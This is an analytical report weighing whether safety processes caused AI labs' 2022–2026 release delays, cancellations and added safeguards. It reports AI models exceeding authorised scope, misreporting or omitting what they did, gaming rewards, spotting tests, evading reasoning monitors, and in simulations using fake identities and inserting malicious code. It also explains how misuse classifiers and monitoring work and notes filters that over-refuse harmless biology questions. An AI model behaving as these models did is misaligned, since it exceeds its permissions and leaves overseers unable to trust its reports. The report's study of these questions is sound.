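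Ordinary engineering remains the most serious alternative explanation for the launch date. Astra was still in training that summer, and a model that grew out of OpenAI's largest training run might have needed until September anyway. If so, the safety work happened alongside the remaining engineering and added little or no delay, as with the filter and the fault in the invented example.

Competition is a poor explanation for the delay, but it may help explain why it ended in a week when three rivals had news. Government involvement could also have lengthened the delay. The Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release, and OpenAI planned to have government agencies test Astra. Waiting for the agencies' results would look the same from outside as waiting for OpenAI's own reviewers.

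Staff and investors also affected the incentives to pause. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had just signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons to publicise its caution. These pressures could explain why OpenAI slowed down in general, but not why it singled out Astra on 7 August and tied the restrictions to one threshold.

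The finding very probably interrupted work on Astra that OpenAI would otherwise have continued. It probably delayed the launch as well, but that delay could be anywhere from zero to four weeks.

### Anthropic's pause in the same month

Anthropic appeared to take the opposite view. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic published a Risk Report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. When OpenAI announced its pause, Axios described the two companies as publicly diverging.

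The difference was smaller than it seemed. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it too had paused some training. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests, and it had stopped all such tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs. For several weeks, it also paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, so the pause was almost certainly under way when the company published its report on 14 August.

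The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out that the Risk Report covered the period to 15 July, which was before Anthropic had found the incidents. A company can also close some of the environments in which it trains its best models while believing that it need not stop work on those models. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that it wanted time to set up real-time monitoring and better isolate its test systems. But a reader who compared the two companies on 18 August would have counted one training pause when there had been two.

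By the tests above, Anthropic's pause closely resembles OpenAI's two-week pause. An accident came first, no published rule seems to have required the response, and the company added protections against the same kind of accident before resuming. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that such pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI also had the Astra finding, with a threshold it had written down in advance.

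Anthropic's August post also describes a much smaller delay that is easier to measure. In February, the company noticed that Mythos Preview, which was still in training, was learning to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic threw away three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier saved version. The trigger, the lost time and the remedy are all specific, and the delay can be measured against the training run itself. But engineering reasons explain the decision nearly as well as safety reasons do, because customers don't want a model that games its instructions either.

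The same post shows why the order of events matters. In an effort that began in early April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. The company was worried that its exposure to attackers was growing faster than its defences. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer. This may have been a considerable sacrifice for security, but it began before the July incidents and so was not a response to them. Readers could easily mistake it for one because the post is about changes made after those incidents.

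### The first Claude

Anthropic's oldest example predates every published safety framework. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Amodei said that the company he leads had held back the first version of its Claude model for roughly six months in 2022. The think tank's president had just said that a cynic would call Anthropic's sense of mission marketing, and had asked him for specific examples.

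Amodei's reasons were that the company was unsure how safe such a new technology was and did not want to start a race. He mentioned no test result or planned launch date. Anthropic could not have been following its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in 2023.

Of the delays discussed here, this one may have set its developer back the most. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the best-known AI company in the world, and Amodei thinks that Anthropic arguably had the chance to take that place. But in mid-2022 nobody knew that a chatbot would attract so many users so quickly, so Anthropic's leaders gave up more than they realized at the time.

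Anthropic opened Claude to the public in March 2023. This timing fits the worry about a race better than the worry about the model's safety, because ChatGPT had already started the race and waiting longer could not prevent it. A young company with few staff and no established product might also have needed some of those months anyway.

If Amodei's account is right, this delay was for the sake of safety. An outsider can learn little from it about a safety process, because the founders were following their own judgement and had no rule or reviewer to overrule them. The delay is better evidence of what they were willing to give up in 2022.

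### OpenAI's open-weight model

In 2025, OpenAI twice postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download, run and alter. In June, Altman moved the release from that month to later in the summer, saying that the research team had done something unexpected and impressive that needed more time. On 11 July, he announced a second delay, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

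The second delay is easier to measure than Astra's. Altman said OpenAI had planned to launch in the week of 14 July, so the delay lasted about three weeks. He gave the planned date only when he cancelled it, the week before, but a false date would have been risky, since many employees and outside partners usually know about a launch by then.

OpenAI did not publicly report an alarming test result. Altman's reason for the delay was that OpenAI could not take the weights back once it had released them. This is a good reason to do more testing before an open release than before an ordinary one, where the company can add a filter later or withdraw the model. At launch, OpenAI published an experiment in which its researchers had trained the model to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version did not reach the High level in OpenAI's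 framework. The experiment fits the stated reason for the delay, but OpenAI didn't show how much of it took place in those three weeks, or that the experiment led to changes in the model.

The earlier postponement is a reason to be cautious about the second explanation, because OpenAI had delayed this same model a month before to make it better. It had a new reason to do so in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day of Altman's second announcement. A wish to improve gpt-oss before people compared the two would explain a three-week delay about as well as safety testing would. The extra tests make a safety cause more likely than not, but OpenAI has not published a dated request from the reviewers, which would settle the matter.

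### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and it had limited the internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

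News reports conflated these delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes a passage in which the six weeks apply to pretraining. Amodei gave no length for the other two delays in the passages that Johnson quoted.

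The pretraining delay has the clearest dates but the vaguest trigger. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the decision. Anthropic thus seems to have adopted the standard at about the same time as it found itself falling short. An outsider who cannot read the standard cannot tell when the company has met it.

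The paused releases, by contrast, followed a specific finding that Anthropic's misuse classifiers, the automatic filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. The remedy is obvious, but Amodei did not say which launches were delayed or by how much. The limits on internal use are the hardest of the three to assess because they have neither a named model nor a date.

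Amodei argued that six weeks is a very substantial delay when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and they rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A one-day rise can have many causes, and it doesn't show that the delay did Anthropic little harm, but it is also no evidence that investors penalized the company for it.

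Archimedes, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, raised the best alternative explanation. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and needed its computers for the later stages of training, so a gap before the next pretraining run would be normal. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public. That makes an outright lie unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against mixed motives. Anthropic could have had a real security problem and also little need to pretrain during those six weeks.

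Anthropic's own records could settle much of this. A schedule from October that reserved chips for pretraining in November would show that the company had changed its plans. Outside evaluators now have nearly as much access as an employee and could ask to see such a schedule. Some evidence will also come in January. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress, so if the company was really waiting for better security, it should be able to describe what it has improved by the time it begins pretraining.

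Amodei also announced a rule that will be easier to check. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Because the company has fixed the length of the delay in advance, an evaluator with access to its logs could check compliance by comparing the date training ended with the date the model was first used in that research.

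## Cancelled and restricted releases

A developer that cancels a finished model usually gives up more than one that launches it late, and it has fewer ordinary reasons to do so. Bugs or a shortage of chips normally delay a launch rather than prevent it. A cancellation is also easier to recognise than a delay. If a company scheduled a model for October and never released it, the plan clearly changed, whereas Astra's September launch may not have been late.

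The loss is much smaller if a replacement arrives soon. Suppose a model would bring in an extra $100 million a month. If the company cancels it and has nothing similar to sell for a year, it gives up $1.2 billion. If a similar model comes out seven weeks after the planned date, the company gives up about $160 million, so the cancellation amounts to a seven-week delay.

Companies also drop many models for commercial reasons, because the models are too slow, too expensive or no better than the current product. A company that drops ten versions a year will probably find something alarming in the test results of at least one, and it could announce that one as a safety cancellation. Such relabelling is less likely if the model was already scheduled for release and customers would have wanted it.

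Staff may also keep using a cancelled model inside the company. If they use it to write code or train its successors, the developer keeps much of the benefit, and the model can still cause harm by acting on its own. A cancellation made outside the written process, like a delay without a written rule, is weaker evidence that the process is binding.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), internal testing had shown that the model did not meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October.

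Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision, saying that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested authorised scope, meaning whether the model does only what it has permission to do, and the other tested whether it accurately reports its actions. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, wrote that the model was not telling people about things it had or had not done. The combination makes these failures worse, because a user who relies on the model's report may never learn that it exceeded its permissions.

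Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. A model that gives up easily is not much use for long tasks, but one that has learned to persist may look for ways around restrictions. This trade-off could explain why a more capable version behaved worse, though Jain's remarks do not establish that it was the cause.

OpenAI also said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The wording suggests a narrow miss, which outsiders can't confirm without the model's scores and the pass mark.

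OpenAI had at least chosen what to measure before it had a reason to cancel anything. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on test results that accompanied the September launch, has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deception of users. OpenAI published the card 25 days before the cancellation, so the company is unlikely to have invented these concerns to justify dropping the model.

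It is less clear whether a written rule required the cancellation. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework concern dangerous abilities, not honesty or staying within scope. The framework may still have applied indirectly. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking and defended its launch partly by citing protections against harmful actions the model might take on its own. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as good at hacking and less likely to respect limits, those protections might no longer have been sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group could have advised against release on that ground, but Jain explained the cancellation in terms of the two evaluations.

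OpenAI had also introduced a separate check on internal use. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process", which a model has to pass before staff may use it. If GPT-6.1 Astra passed this check but failed the one for public release, its developers may have kept using it. If it failed both, the cancellation restricted the model much more. The public accounts do not show which happened.

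They also leave open whether Altman, who has the final say, made the decision himself or delegated it. Jain presented the findings, but that does not show whether Jain's staff recommended the cancellation, whether the Safety Advisory Group voted on it, or whether anyone on the product side argued for launching.

### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI seems to have given up a valuable product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. Some reviewers had criticised GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI had a reason to want a better version on sale. News of the cancellation also came out the day before DevDay, the company's annual conference for developers. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson,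 2026) noted that users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

Jackson expected some people to call the cancellation a stunt to impress investors and the public. He replied that many people who build these models sincerely think they are dangerous, and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The second point is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity.

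Fear of another scandal is a better alternative explanation. By late September, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Releasing a new model with a known tendency to exceed its permissions could have been disastrous for the company, whatever its safety rules required. Without those incidents, the same test results might not have stopped the launch.

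OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. It held back its most capable 6.1 model but went on to release two others in that line, Sol and Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers Terra and includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users.

Another limitation is that Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with a model that also had problems. OpenAI's tests had found GPT-6 Astra better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But on the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's previous models. In these simulations, it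 had created fake identities to deceive developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. The institute noted that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation.

The two sets of results could both be right, since they covered different situations. Even so, OpenAI blocked one model for behaving worse than GPT-6 Astra while it kept selling GPT-6 Astra. A rule that each model must behave at least as well as the last one stops behavior from getting worse, but it gives little protection if the last model was already unsafe.

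### The replacement

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Work on the model was well advanced by 26 October, when testers at SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, already had access to it (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so the cancellation delayed customers' access to a new Astra model by 17 to 47 days.

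OpenAI gave up the finished version of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had said it would keep using the base model for later versions of GPT-6. A base model is what pretraining produces, before further training shapes how the model behaves.

The new model seems to have improved more on one of the two failed measures than on the other. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the release's system card, in which OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those based on agentic work. GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within scope, so this suggests that OpenAI fixed most of that problem.

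It is less clear that the honesty problem was fixed. OpenAI also found that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, a finding that the "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appears to cover. Leaving out an obstacle is not quite the same as misreporting an action, but both mislead the user about what the model has done. OpenAI cancelled one model partly because it reported its actions less honestly than GPT-6 Astra, then released another that was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at a closely related task. The second failure may have been much milder, and a table of all three models' scores on the same tests would show whether it was.

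Good scores are also harder to trust for the new model. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI's position is getting worse if alignment scores stay level while tests become more misleading. That seems right, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

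Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early users complained of GPT-6.2 Astra getting stuck in loops and declaring tasks finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Stopping too soon is the laziness that Jain had warned about, so OpenAI may have made the model more obedient but somewhat less persistent, though ordinary bugs would also explain the complaints.

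AFP described OpenAI's September decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a cancellation, while Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) treated it as a delay. OpenAI did block the model, because it decided not to release that version as planned. For customers, this meant a delay of two and a half to seven weeks. A fair record would list one block and give the date of the replacement next to it.

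The episode is stronger evidence that OpenAI's tests can change a release than the September launch date is, because a scheduled and apparently attractive product never went on sale. The August restrictions on Astra are better evidence about the written framework, because they followed from a threshold that OpenAI had defined in advance.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can also restrict a release to some customers. It usually gives up less by doing this than by blocking the release, because it still earns some money, sees how the model behaves in real use and can widen access later without publicly reversing itself. A developer may also have business reasons for a restriction. If it is short of chips, for example, it might serve only its most important customers at first.

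In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to approved organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It set up Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations used the model to secure their software. This approach suits the danger because the same skill that helps attackers break into software also helps defenders repair it. Giving defenders the model first lets them fix some of the flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. A shortage of chips wouldn't explain why the programme was built around security work, though it could explain the short list of customers.

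Outside evidence partly supports Anthropic's account of the danger. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish a clear practical gain in finding them. The jump in exploitation indicates that Anthropic was not simply advertising an ordinary model as a dangerous one.

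Anthropic seems to have chosen the restriction independently of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A written policy that required a restriction could also state the conditions for lifting it. When leaders instead restrict a model by choice, they can lift the restriction by choice too, and outsiders have no rule to compare either decision with.

If this is right, the policy also looks incomplete, since it would have let Anthropic sell to everyone a model that the company considered too dangerous for general release. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, has explicit thresholds for hacking. The Mythos restriction is still evidence that Anthropic's test results can affect who gets a model, but it doesn't show that the published policy influenced that decision.

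On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use. The company announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. For most customers, the restriction therefore delayed access to this class of model by about two months. If Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lead is roughly right, Anthropic gave up general sales for less than a third of that lead.

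This assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, but the company may have planned from the beginning to offer a few customers a preview and hold the general release until summer. A launch plan from before the hacking tests would show whether the results changed anything. If the plan was for general release in April, the tests probably caused the restriction. If the plan was already limited to a small group of customers, the tests may have affected only which customers Anthropic picked.

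OpenAI had done something similar in 2019, before any AI developer had a safety framework. It held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of worries about misuse. It released smaller versions first, then published the full model that November because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic, by contrast, added a new protection before it opened up access to a Mythos-class model. Anthropic's approach gives outsiders more to check because they can test a protection, whereas a few months without evidence of misuse may only mean that nobody has tried yet.

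### Blocks imposed by governments

Sometimes a government stops a release. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI added more information about privacy, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check.

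The dispute was about privacy, but an order about a model's hacking or biological weapons risks would raise the same problem for anyone judging the company's safety process. Outsiders see a block followed by required safeguards. A company with an excellent safety process and a company with none would both be likely to obey a regulator that can impose large fines, so the likelihood ratio for compliance is close to 1.

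If the government was right, a government order may count slightly against the company's internal process, since the company had been willing to offer the product without the protections the government wanted. But regulators can make mistakes or apply a different standard from the company's reviewers, so a company that disagrees with an order has not necessarily been careless.

A government order also makes it hard to know what the company would have done without it. The company's reviewers might have recommended blocking the release, or they might have approved it. A recommendation written before the order arrived would show which. A company may also cancel a launch because it expects an order, in which case the decision is formally its own but the pressure comes from outside.

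Jackson agreed with OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but thought the company should not have been the one to make it. He argued that governments should assess whether models are safe enough to release, because developers have strong financial reasons to take risks. Such a system might well prevent some dangerous launches, but it would also make cancelled releases weaker evidence of what happens inside the companies, unless each developer had to record its own recommendation before the government announced a decision.

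## Safeguards required before a launch

A binding safety process will probably affect launches mainly by adding conditions to them. Reviewers who worry about one dangerous ability have little reason to stop a whole model if a filter would deal with the danger, and a product team that wants to keep its launch date will often accept the filter. Safety frameworks also usually require stronger safeguards, and only rarely a halt, when a model crosses a capability threshold. The model then launches on the planned day with a protection it would otherwise have lacked, so an observer who counts only delays and blocks, which attract the most attention, will miss the intervention.

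Claims that a safety process made a developer add safeguards before a launch are hard to judge because nearly every new model comes with some new protection. An observer should first find the rule that required the safeguard and check when the developer wrote it. The observer should then establish what protections the developer already had, what it added, how much computing power and staff time the addition took, and how much it frustrated customers. The hardest step is finding evidence that the developer would not have made the change anyway. A filter against illegal images, for example, protects a company from prosecution, so it would probably exist without any safety framework. A filter that blocks some biology students' questions to stop a very small number of would-be terrorists has a weaker commercial case.

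### Anthropic's ASL-3 rule

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its first model to launch with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy then required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained at the launch that the requirement also covered any model the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below this threshold.

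Anthropic called the move a precaution because it did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Under the rule, however, that uncertainty was enough to require the stronger protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. A launch with only the older protections would have been hard to reconcile with the policy.

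ASL-3's standard for misuse required Anthropic to make its systems "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". This included building several layers of defence, having people attack them, watching for successful attacks and repairing weaknesses quickly. The standard for theft required Anthropic to protect the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run a copy, against most attackers.

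Neither standard has a numerical pass mark. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that the misuse standard has several reasonable readings. It chose to identify the most likely ways an AI model could help someone build such weapons and to put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to block every path or stop every attempt. This is sensible, since no filter is perfect, but it means Anthropic judged its safeguards against its own interpretation of its own rule. The first filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold names three other kinds.

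### How the filters work and what they cost

Before ASL-3, Anthropic relied mainly on training its models to refuse dangerous requests. People could get around this training with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying because they work on most questions in a subject, and building a weapon takes weeks or months and dozens of questions. When Anthropic first made its commitment, almost anyone could easily find and use such jailbreaks.

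The main addition was a pair of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor each conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. The input classifier reads the user's message and can block it. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set limit. The researchers trained both classifiers on artificial examples that an AI model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

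In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without them. Anthropic also invited the public to attack an early version. It reported that 339 people got a forbidden answer to the first of eight questions, but only four of them got answers to all eight, taking an average of about 50 hours. These results came from classifiers for chemical weapons, and the ones Anthropic put on Opus 4 were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests. The tests are therefore better evidence that the method works than that the launched product was well protected.

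The research version raised the computing cost of running the model by 23.7%. A company that spent $100 million a year on answering users' questions would have to spend almost $24 million more. The share of ordinary conversations that the system refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic noted that this increase was not statistically significant.

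That average is a poor measure of the burden on biologists and chemists, whom the filters affect most. In one of Anthropic's experiments, after researchers retrained a classifier to resist new jailbreaks, the share of questions it wrongly blocked in a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The problem persisted in later models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a cut of about 85% in the number of biology questions that Claude Fable 5 passed to a weaker model. Many of the affected users had only wanted help with everyday matters such as lab results or symptoms.

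For Opus 4 itself, Anthropic described the extra computing as "moderate" and gave no figure. Sharma and colleagues considered the research version's 23.7% increase compatible with practical use, but Anthropic researchers later wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) that the earlier system's computing demands had limited its viability. Their replacement screens every conversation with a detector that reads the main model's internal activity and needs very little computing. Only suspicious conversations go to a classifier that needs more. The replacement adds a fortieth as much computing as an intermediate design, which itself added about 50% more than the original. That is roughly 0.9% extra computing (23.7% × 1.5 / 40), consistent with Anthropic's figure of about 1%.

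How much a safeguard proves therefore depends on when the company used it. A company may have given up considerable computing power to run these filters in 2025, but running them now takes very little.

### Would Anthropic have built them anyway?

The best evidence that the policy caused the work is a footnote from January 2025, four months before Opus 4 came out, in which Sharma and colleagues wrote that they had done their research as part of Anthropic's commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy. No launch depended on the classifiers yet, so the researchers had no example of the policy affecting a launch to publicize. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic also decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had established a need for them. It applied them to Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, whose test results did not approach the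 threshold. A company that wanted the classifiers for general reasons would have had less reason to treat the two models differently, though it might have done so to save money on the cheaper one.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, gave a detailed account in February 2026. He believes the company would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak for weapons-related purposes without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to.

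According to Karnofsky, much of the effort went into getting the rest of the company to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff dealt with customers whose legitimate work the filters had blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and made sure that partners selling Anthropic's models ran the same filters. These people had different managers, and many had more pressing work or doubted the danger. The policy made the goal public, so everyone knew that leadership supported it. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that might weaken the protections. When someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next safeguards report.

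Karnofsky is unsure whether this work was worth it. The filters protect against a narrow set of dangers, and moderate protection against many more dangers might have been a better use of the same effort. Nine months after the launch, despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk the filters address was high.

Karnofsky has a more mixed view of the security work. He thinks it was good that the policy led Anthropic to hire and build more for security. But the policy also concentrated attention on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold them. Because the weights are so large, a thief would then need a long time to copy them out, and the company could notice. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected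 it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required protection against theft by sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard was lower, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that version even without the new limits on data.

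Karnofsky has a reason to credit such policies with results, since he helped develop the idea in 2023. He also led the 2026 rewrite, which dropped the promise to pause, and his account suits that change because it attributes most of the policy's influence to publicly declared goals. In its official assessment, Anthropic (2026) agrees that the policy spurred it to develop stronger safeguards, calling the policy an "internal forcing function", but the assessment accompanied the policy whose rewrite he led, so it is hardly independent.

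Even so, his testimony is worth much more than an executive's assurance that the company takes safety seriously. He describes particular kinds of work, so colleagues could contradict him, and he volunteers that the policy may have directed effort to the wrong places and that it created pressure to judge models safe. His account would be stronger if he named a decision in which a product team was overruled.

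His account is also better evidence that the policy helped Anthropic's leaders get something done than that it could make them do something they opposed. They supported the filters, but without the policy they would probably have ended up with weaker ones because busy teams had other priorities. The process therefore did change what the company did, but an outsider can't tell from this what would happen if the leaders wanted to launch without a safeguard.

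Anthropic says that some other companies have since adopted similar filters for biological weapons, and it takes this as a sign of its policy's influence. It could equally mean that Anthropic would eventually have built such filters without a policy. Comparing the companies doesn't show whether it would have, because leading rivals such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and those frameworks may have led to their filters.

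### Astra's new protections

The Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal report about Astra's protections when it made its recommendation before the launch. OpenAI summarized that report in Astra's system card but didn't publish the recommendation, so outsiders can't tell whether the group approved the first plan it saw or asked for stronger protections.

The public can, however, compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it.

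| Safeguard | Before Astra | At Astra's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of jailbreak prompts that seek hacking help | 59% in tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% |
| Monitoring of models that use tools inside OpenAI | Internal deployments and major training runs, but not every run | All use of Astra with tools |
| Monitoring of customers' tasks for unauthorised actions by the model | No comparable system | All use of Astra with tools, though the system cannot always intervene |
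| Test tasks in writing exploits that the model completes for users without special access | 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4% |

These figures show a changed product, but they say much less about the cause of each change.

#### Refusals

Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This probably overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI told other AI models to write the attacks in its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts so that they would get past GPT models. OpenAI warns that earlier models do badly on these sets for this reason. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a random 10% of prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts that beat the first model, that model will fail on all of them, while the second will fail on only about 10%.

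OpenAI's second kind of test is less prone to this problem because attackers could hold a longer conversation with each model and adapt to its answers. Astra again did better than earlier models, so the improvement is probably real, even if it is smaller than the gap between the two percentages. Neither test included OpenAI's separate filters, so neither measures how likely a jailbreak is to work on the finished product.

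The Critical finding in August probably did not cause most of this improvement. OpenAI says it has strengthened its hacking safeguards at each launch since February, when it released the first model it treated as High. It attributes Astra's better compliance with restrictions to long-running projects, some of which changed the pretraining data. The August finding came too late to have caused the changes to that data.

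Safeguards also improved in biology, where Astra had not reached the Critical level. SecureBio found that a protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was evidently making its models harder to misuse in general. The framework may still have driven this work, since models at the High level also need safeguards, but the new threshold that Astra crossed can't explain much of it.

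With the stricter behaviour, the model refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests in SecureBio's tests, up from 1%. OpenAI also warned that Astra's checks would cause more friction at launch than the company ultimately wanted, and might stop legitimate work with no obvious connection to hacking.

#### Monitoring

Monitoring has the clearest link to the framework. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI required it for all reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended the requirement to all other internal use of Astra with tools. The break-in explains the first expansion, but the second applied only to the model that had triggered the finding.

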